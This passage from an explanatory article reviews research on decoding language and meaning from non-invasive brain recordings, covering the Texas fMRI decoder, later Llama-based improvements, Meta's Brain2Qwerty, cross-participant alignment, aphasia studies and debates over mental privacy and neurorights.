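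They did test their other system, which feeds brain activity into Llama 3.2, without the brain recordings, and it performed just as well. When they instead removed the preceding words of the story, its accuracy fell to about zero, so Llama had been predicting from the text. This failure doesn't apply to the Texas decoder, which starts without any of the story's text and has repeatedly scored higher with brain data than without it.

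Text generated without brain data is not always a fair comparison, though. A system trained on brain recordings of stories can learn what stories sound like, and so do better than a language model without that training, even if it decodes nothing. To control for this, Ye and colleagues gave their own decoder, which also feeds brain activity into a language model, real recordings from the wrong moments. When the decoder continued a passage from the Texas stories, BLEU-1 was 0.167 with the mismatched recordings and 0.190 with the right ones. They also showed human judges 3,000 pairs of outputs and asked which was closer in meaning to the original. The judges preferred the text from the right recordings 48% of the time and the text from the wrong ones 39% of the time, and couldn't decide in the rest. The difference is statistically significant but not large, and most of the quality of the text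 evidently came from the language model and the prompt.

### The 2024 improvements

Antonello and colleagues took the encoding model's features from Llama-2, combined many decodings of the same scan, and measured how much these two changes improved the decoder. The table gives BERTScore in standard deviations above chance, averaged over three participants with 20 hours of training data each.

| Source of features | One decoding | 20 combined | 50 combined |
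|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 16.0 | 19.6 | not given |
| Llama-2 | 17.5 | 22.8 | 23.0 |

The rise from 16.0 to 23.0 is an improvement of 44%. The decoder used the recording from a single hearing of the test story, so the result doesn't rely on averaging repeated scans. Going from 20 decodings to 50 took more computing time but barely improved the scores, and the first participant's score fell.

Text can score this far above chance without being nearly perfect. The brain-free texts all get very similar averages over a whole story, so even a modest improvement is many standard deviations. Over single windows, which vary more, the third participant's average rose from 3.7 to 5.2, compared with 18.7 to 26.1 for the whole story. Some of the gain may also come from choosing text that suits BERTScore, because the method for combining texts picks the one with the highest BERTScore against the others,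 and the researchers then judged the result by the same measure.

Their second measure avoids this problem because it doesn't involve generating text. The researchers mixed the words the participant heard with more than 140,000 other passages, then ranked all of them by how well they fitted the recording according to the encoding and noise models. The higher the true passage ranks, the more information the models have extracted. The researchers measured this information in bits, each of which halves the number of candidate passages.

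For the third participant, the GPT-1 version extracted 11.1 bits per brain image (TR) and the Llama-2 version 13.9, enough to narrow the candidate passages by factors of about 2,200 and 15,000 respectively. With Llama-2, the true passage ranked first for over 30% of the roughly 900 images. The bits can't be added up over time to give a rate of communication, since neighbouring images reflect many of the same words. Recognising a passage is also easier than writing it, because the correct passage is already among the candidates.

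Antonello and colleagues then estimated how much better the decoder could get with the same scanner. They replaced the encoding model's predictions with the participant's average response to nine other hearings of the same story, which is about as good as a prediction could be. This added 2.7 bits. A better noise model, estimated from the same repeats, added 1.2 bits. They regard both gains as lower bounds, although they left out the first participant, whose responses varied too much between hearings.

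The improved text still varies in accuracy. In one test passage, the narrator has no shoes and no wallet but is fine because she has her cigarettes, and she then describes living with someone who has a very bad temper. The third participant's text includes "i have no savings but i'm not homeless", and then "my dad is an alcoholic he was always abusive". The facts are wrong, but the text keeps the ideas of getting by with very little and of a frightening person at home. The second participant's text for the same passage is about why people have trouble finding jobs.

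### Brain2Qwerty

Meta, which owns Facebook, has built a decoder called Brain2Qwerty that also works without surgery and gets far more words right. *Brain-to-Text Decoding* (2025) describes the first version. Thirty-five volunteers read a sentence, memorised it briefly, and typed it on a keyboard while a scanner recorded their brain activity. With MEG, which records magnetic fields, the published version got 29% of characters wrong, according to The Decoder. With EEG, which uses electrodes on the scalp, it got 65% wrong.

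*Accurate Decoding of Natural Sentences from Non-Invasive Brain Recordings* (Zhang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) describes the second version, which used ten hours of MEG from each of nine people. Its average word error rate (WER) was 39%. For the best participant, it decoded half of the sentences with no more than one wrong word.

Brain2Qwerty also uses a language model to correct its output, so its performance may not depend on the brain signal, as was the case with the Llama system. *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* (2026) tested the first version by replacing the MEG recordings with artificial signals that kept only the timing. Accuracy on individual characters, adjusted so that common letters don't dominate, fell from 35% to 7%, close to the chance level of about 3%. Nearly all of the performance therefore depends on the brain signal.

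But the signal comes from a very different activity. Typing a letter requires a particular finger movement at a particular moment, and the errors in *Brain-to-Text Decoding* suggest that the system relies on the brain activity that controls those movements. MEG is fast enough for the system to analyse half a second at a time. The Texas participants lay still and listened, and their decoder had to infer the meaning of what they heard from the much slower BOLD signal.

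Meta's *From Brain Waves to Words* (2026) compares the 61% word accuracy of Brain2Qwerty's second version with 8% for "other non-invasive methods", which it doesn't name. The Texas decoder's word error rate of 92% would give the same 8%. Yang, Duan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Brain-to-Language Decoding*, a survey of the field, that exact transcription and the reconstruction of meaning need different tests, and that researchers should not pool their scores. Word accuracy is a sensible test for Brain2Qwerty, whose users typed a known sentence, but a good paraphrase from the Texas decoder would score close to zero on it.

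## Imagined stories, silent films and the need for cooperation

A communication aid would have to decode what a person wants to say rather than a story they are hearing. By autumn 2021, Tang and Huth's team was testing the decoder on stories that the three participants told silently in their heads. The team also scanned the participants while they watched silent films. The results raised privacy concerns, so the team checked whether the decoder would work on people who had not trained it or did not want it to work.

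### Decoding without speech

In the first of these tests, participants silently told one of five rehearsed stories, each about a minute long. The researchers could tell from the decoder's text which of the five it was, NIH reports. The text was less accurate for imagined stories than for heard ones but better than chance, according to Scientific American.

Picking the right story out of five is much easier than transcribing it. It takes only $\log_2 5 \approx 2.3$ bits of information from the whole minute, or about 30 brain images. With heard speech, Antonello and colleagues later extracted 11.1 bits from a single image. A decoder could get most of the words wrong and still identify the right story, as long as it got the topic roughly right.

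A rehearsed story is also unlike most thinking, because the person already knows what comes next and tells it on purpose. Huth told Brisbin (2023), in *‘Science fiction into science fact’*, that the decoder works only if a person is "very deliberately, actively sort of thinking a sentence". The test is therefore weak evidence of how well the decoder would work on daydreams or passing thoughts.

For the second test, participants watched four short animated films with the sound off. The decoder had learned only from speech, yet it described some of the events accurately. Huth found this more surprising than the results with imagined stories. According to Scientific American, he told reporters that the decoder was picking up something "deeper than language".

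The films do show that the decoder relies on more than sound. A voxel that responded only to the sound of the word "dog" would not respond when a dog ran across a silent screen. To produce text about the dog, the decoder needs voxels that respond similarly to seeing an event and to hearing about it. The 2022 conference abstract by Tang and colleagues gives further evidence. Participants heard the same recording of several speakers more than once, attending to a different speaker each time, and the decoder reconstructed the speech of whichever speaker they were attending to.

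"Deeper than language" is harder to establish, because people may describe a film to themselves in words as they watch. A reviewer raised this problem with *Modality-Agnostic Decoding of Vision and Language from fMRI*, a study of decoders that work on both pictures and text. The reviewer pointed out that if participants use "inner speech when viewing images", a decoder can succeed with both pictures and text without finding any abstract meaning common to the two.

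Brain recordings don't settle whether people narrate wordless films to themselves. In *The Language Network Reliably “Tracks” Naturalistic Meaningful Nonverbal Stimuli*, researchers showed people wordless material, including a *Mr. Bean* clip and an animation of geometric shapes acting out a story. Activity in the brain's language network reliably tracked this material. That could be because the viewers were narrating, or because the network also processes nonverbal meaning.

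Horikawa (2025), in *Mind captioning*, found that decoding doesn't always require inner speech. He trained decoders on six people watching videos and got accurate descriptions even without the language network. When one participant watched someone jump from the top of a waterfall, the system's hundredth guess was "a person jumps over a deep water fall on a mountain ridge", according to Scientific American's *AI Decodes Visual Brain Activity*. But because Horikawa trained his decoders on videos, they could draw on visual areas that a decoder trained on speech probably can't use as well, so the participants in Texas may still have been narrating the films to themselves.

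### Decoding from one region

The team also ran the decoder separately on three brain regions known to be active during language processing. By most measures, it scored far above chance with any one of them. Using only the prefrontal region, at the front of the brain, the decoder reproduced most of the word sequences it had found using the whole brain. It did the same using only a region further back, where the parietal, temporal and occipital lobes meet.

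NIH takes this as a sign that each region represents the words and phrases separately. Some of the overlap in wording must come from GPT-1, because it generates the candidate words in every case, but GPT-1 alone would score only at chance.

A patient who loses one region to a stroke may therefore still have another that the decoder can use. A portable device also might not have to cover the whole head.

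### The 2023 privacy tests

To test whether a person could skip the long training, the researchers used decoders trained on other people's brain data. UT Austin News reported that the results were unintelligible. The 2022 abstract is milder, describing such decoders as "substantially worse" than ones trained on the person's own data. People have largely the same specialised brain regions, but the exact layout differs, so weights learned for a voxel in one brain are of little use for the voxel in the same place in another.

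The team then tested whether the three participants could block decoders trained on their own brain activity. While a story played, they named and imagined animals, or silently told themselves a different story. Science News also lists maths problems among the tasks. During these tasks, the decoder could no longer recover the story they were hearing.

Huth said in Scientific American's *Advances in Mind-Decoding Technologies Raise Hopes (and Worries)* that the researchers also could not decode what the participants were thinking about instead. This is odd, since the decoder could follow imagined stories when nothing else was playing. One possible explanation is that the scanner records a mixture of the responses to both stories, while the decoder looks for a single text that fits the whole mixture.

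These tests are reassuring about the 2023 decoder, but the conditions strongly favoured resistance. The participants knew exactly what the system did, and Huth was one of them. The tests don't show whether a frightened or exhausted prisoner could keep naming animals for hours, or whether a better decoder could separate the two streams of thought. A person also can't resist the decoding of recordings they have already made willingly.

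### Transferring a decoder to a new person

In May 2023, Huth told Brisbin that applying one person's model to someone else "doesn't work at all, currently". A year later, in *Semantic decoding across participants and stimulus modalities*, Tang and Huth (2024) presented a way to do this using functional alignment, a method for learning how activity in one brain corresponds to activity in another.

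A new participant and a "reference" participant, who already has a decoder, watch the same film or hear the same stories. A linear model then learns to predict each voxel in the reference brain from many voxels in the new one:

$$\hat{r}_j(t) = \sum_i c_{ij}\, g_i(t)$$

Here $g_i(t)$ is the activity of voxel $i$ in the new participant, $\hat{r}_j(t)$ is the predicted activity of voxel $j$ in the reference participant, and $c_{ij}$ is a learned weight. When the new participant hears an unfamiliar story, the model converts their recorded brain activity into predicted activity for the reference brain. The reference participant's decoder then turns this prediction into text. The two brains don't need the same layout, because the model can match any voxel in one to any combination of voxels in the other.

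The study had three participants, and each took a turn as the newcomer while the other two served as references. The reference decoders were trained on 10 hours of stories. The transferred decoders scored 9.2 standard deviations above chance on BERTScore when aligned using 70 minutes of stories, and 8.3 when aligned using 70 minutes of silent films. A decoder trained on 10 hours of the newcomer's own data scored 15.3, so the transferred decoders reached 60% and 54% of that score.

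They also beat decoders trained from scratch on the same small amount of the new participant's data. For films, the researchers trained these comparison decoders on transcripts of audio descriptions, the narration made for blind viewers.

The journal version appeared in *Current Biology* in February 2025. Live Science's *AI 'brain decoder' can read a person's thoughts with just a quick* gives an example of text from a decoder aligned with films. In the story, a woman says "I'm a waitress at an ice cream parlor" and adds that she knows she doesn't want to stay there. The decoder produced "I was at a job I thought was boring" and went on to mention taking orders, but not ice cream. The article describes decoders trained the long way as only "slightly more accurate", which is hard to reconcile with the conference paper's figures of 15.3 against 8.3.

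Other people's recordings are most useful when a new participant has very little data. Jalouzot and colleagues found that pooling data from several people didn't improve decoding, but their participants each had hours of their own data, so this finding doesn't conflict with the success of alignment.

Tang and Huth (2026), in *Rapid cortical mapping with cross-participant encoding models*, found a similar pattern when they transferred encoding models to map which concepts each part of a new person's brain responds to. They chained two models, one predicting the reference participants' brain activity from the words and the other predicting the new person's activity from that of the reference participants. With stories, the chained models' advantage over a model trained only on the new person shrank as that person's data increased, but it remained after more than three hours of data.

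The study had four healthy participants. About 24 minutes of stories, or 20 minutes of silent films, produced a map with many of the same details as one based on five hours of the person's own data. To compare the models, the researchers simulated each voxel's response to 10,470 words and identified the 20 that produced the strongest responses under each model. Most of these words differed, but the overlap reached more than 10%, or about two words in 20, compared with about one in 500 expected by chance. Adding a second reference participant helped more than adding a third.

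In 2023, Martin Schrimpf, a neuroscientist at the Swiss university EPFL, guessed that decoders would need less customisation as researchers found more in common between brains. Scientific American reported that Huth expected the opposite, because more accurate models would be more detailed. Each has been partly right so far. Alignment has cut the time a new person needs from many hours to about one hour, but a decoder trained on that person still works much better.

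The newcomer still has to cooperate by lying motionless in a scanner and watching the films. But agreeing to watch Pixar shorts is very different from agreeing to let researchers decode one's language. Tang and Huth warn that alignment with films can "obscure the relationship" between the data people give and what researchers can decode from it. Someone who once took part in an unrelated film study might have supplied enough data for alignment, if a reference participant later watched the same film. To decode anything other than the film, a researcher would also need to scan the person while they were hearing or thinking it.

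### People with aphasia

The same feature that complicates consent could help people with aphasia, a language disorder that affects about a million people in the United States. Many of them have trouble understanding speech as well as producing it, so hours of podcasts would be poor training material, but silent films don't require them to understand speech.

Tang and Huth first tested the decoder on healthy participants by simulating damage to the brain regions that strokes often affect in aphasia. *Improved Brain Decoder Holds Promise for Communication in People With Aphasia* (Airhart, 2025) reports that the decoder could still produce text about the story. Simulating damage by removing a region's data can't show how the rest of the brain changes after a stroke.

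In *Mapping and decoding semantic representations in aphasia after stroke* (2025), Tang, Millanski and colleagues scanned two people with aphasia and three healthy controls. One patient had mild to moderate aphasia that mainly affected speaking. The other had severe difficulty speaking and understanding, and impaired control of speech movements. Everyone watched an hour of silent films and heard three hours of stories, which the researchers used to transfer decoders from the controls to the patients. The decoders recovered the gist of new films and stories. In the undamaged parts of the patients' brains, concepts were arranged much as they were in the controls.

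These results also bear on whether people were narrating the silent films to themselves. A person with severe aphasia would presumably find that hard, so decoding films from such a person's brain activity suggests that the system can pick up meaning without a fluent inner commentary. This evidence is tentative at best, because it comes from only one severe case, with no direct check on that person's inner speech.

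The group's 2026 follow-up, *Decoding concept representations in aphasia after stroke*, extends the decoding to what participants with aphasia imagined. It also compares how much information the brains of people with and without aphasia processed, and finds similar amounts for non-verbal material.

Swiderski, Bohland and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Level Semantic Representations Remain Decodable in Chronic Post-Stroke Aphasia*, reached a compatible result by a different method. Six people with long-term aphasia and eight healthy adults looked at pictures of 57 objects and silently thought of each one's features. The researchers could still detect the meanings of the individual concepts in the patients' brain activity. (Stephen Wilson of the University of Queensland worked on this study and on the Texas aphasia studies, so they aren't entirely independent.)

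Nobody in these studies used a decoder to hold a conversation. Finding the sentence that a patient is struggling to say is much harder than recovering the gist of a known film, especially when the researchers have no original to check the result against. Huth told Live Science that building an interface for this was one of the team's next steps.

### Outside the scanner

Even a good decoder would be of limited use to patients if it needed an fMRI machine, which fills a room and costs millions of dollars. Huth's preferred alternative is functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS), which measures blood oxygen by shining light through the skull from a wearable cap. He told UT Austin News that fNIRS detects "exactly the same kind of signal" as fMRI, but at lower resolution.

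To see how much resolution matters, the researchers blurred their fMRI data to match the best research-grade fNIRS headsets. The decoded text "doesn't get that much worse", Huth said in Scientific American's feature on mind-decoding. But blurring imitates only one weakness of fNIRS, its low resolution. Hair and scalp also interfere with the light, which reaches only the outer part of the brain. The resolution of the cheaper headsets already on sale is far too low for the decoder.

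Huth has been working on a suitable device with scientists at Washington University. Decoding with optical imaging is still at an earlier stage and far from producing running text. *Multisensory naturalistic decoding with high-density diffuse optical tomography* describes a denser form of optical imaging that can identify which film clip a person is watching, and suggests that this may be a first step toward decoding meaning. *Simultaneous EEG and fNIRS recordings for semantic decoding of imagined animals and tools* provides recordings for the much simpler task of telling whether someone is thinking of an animal or a tool.

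If portable decoding did work, people might also use it outside hospitals. Huth suggested to Brisbin that they could use it at home to search for things or control a computer without typing.

### Rules for brain data

When the decoder first worked, Huth was delighted but soon became alarmed. "We can look inside my brain," he recalled thinking. He and Tang then read about the ethics and drew up limits on the use of such systems. Scientific American's feature lists several of these limits. Nobody should decode a person without their knowledge, or while they are resting rather than doing a task. Courts should not use decoders at all, and users should be able to confirm what a decoder produces. For example, a paralysed patient could answer yes or no when asked whether the text was right.

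The last rule follows from how the decoder works. GPT-1 turns even a wrong guess into a fluent sentence, so an outsider can't tell a good decoding from a bad one by reading it. This makes inaccuracy a danger in itself. Huth pointed out to Brisbin that police have used polygraphs despite their poor accuracy.

Both researchers want laws in place before the technology is good enough to abuse. "This can't work yet to do really nefarious things," Tang told Scientific American in 2023, adding that policies should come before it can. They have also applied for a patent, which gives them a financial interest in the technology's future. In November 2025, Huth still thought that neither his decoder nor Horikawa's had crossed a line, because both need consent and can't read private thoughts. "Nobody has shown you can do that, yet," he said in Scientific American's report on mind captioning.

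Rafael Yuste, a neuroscientist at Columbia University, considers the danger more urgent. He calls the loss of mental privacy something "we have to fight today" and fears it could be irreversible. He worries most about devices that don't require surgery, because companies can sell them to the public without the strict oversight that applies to medical implants. In 2017 he brought together nearly 30 experts, whose work led to five proposed "neurorights", including rights to mental privacy and free will.

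Yuste's concern comes partly from his own experiments, in which his team made mice see images that weren't there by activating cells in their brains. In the Scientific American feature, he argues that scientists will soon be able to do to people anything they can already do to mice. This argument applies weakly to the Texas decoder, because the decoder only records brain activity, while the experiments activated cells in genetically engineered mice with surgical implants.

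Yuste's case about companies is stronger, because it doesn't depend on future breakthroughs. The Neurorights Foundation, which he co-founded, examined the user agreements of 30 neurotechnology companies. Yuste said that all of them claimed ownership of users' brain data and most claimed the right to sell it. 虎嗅网's *科技巨头想收割你的大脑* (2026) instead reports that all but one had unrestricted access to the data and two thirds could share it. Either way, companies may be storing recordings that future software could interpret far better than today's can.

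Some governments have begun to protect brain data. Chile amended its constitution to do so in 2021, and its Supreme Court later ruled against Emotiv, a company that sells EEG headsets. Colorado passed a law on neural data in 2024, and California followed. Yuste also wants an international treaty and an agency to oversee it, like the one for atomic energy. Jared Genser, a human rights lawyer who co-founded the foundation with him, thinks it would be quicker to extend the privacy protections in existing treaties, which bind more than 170 countries.
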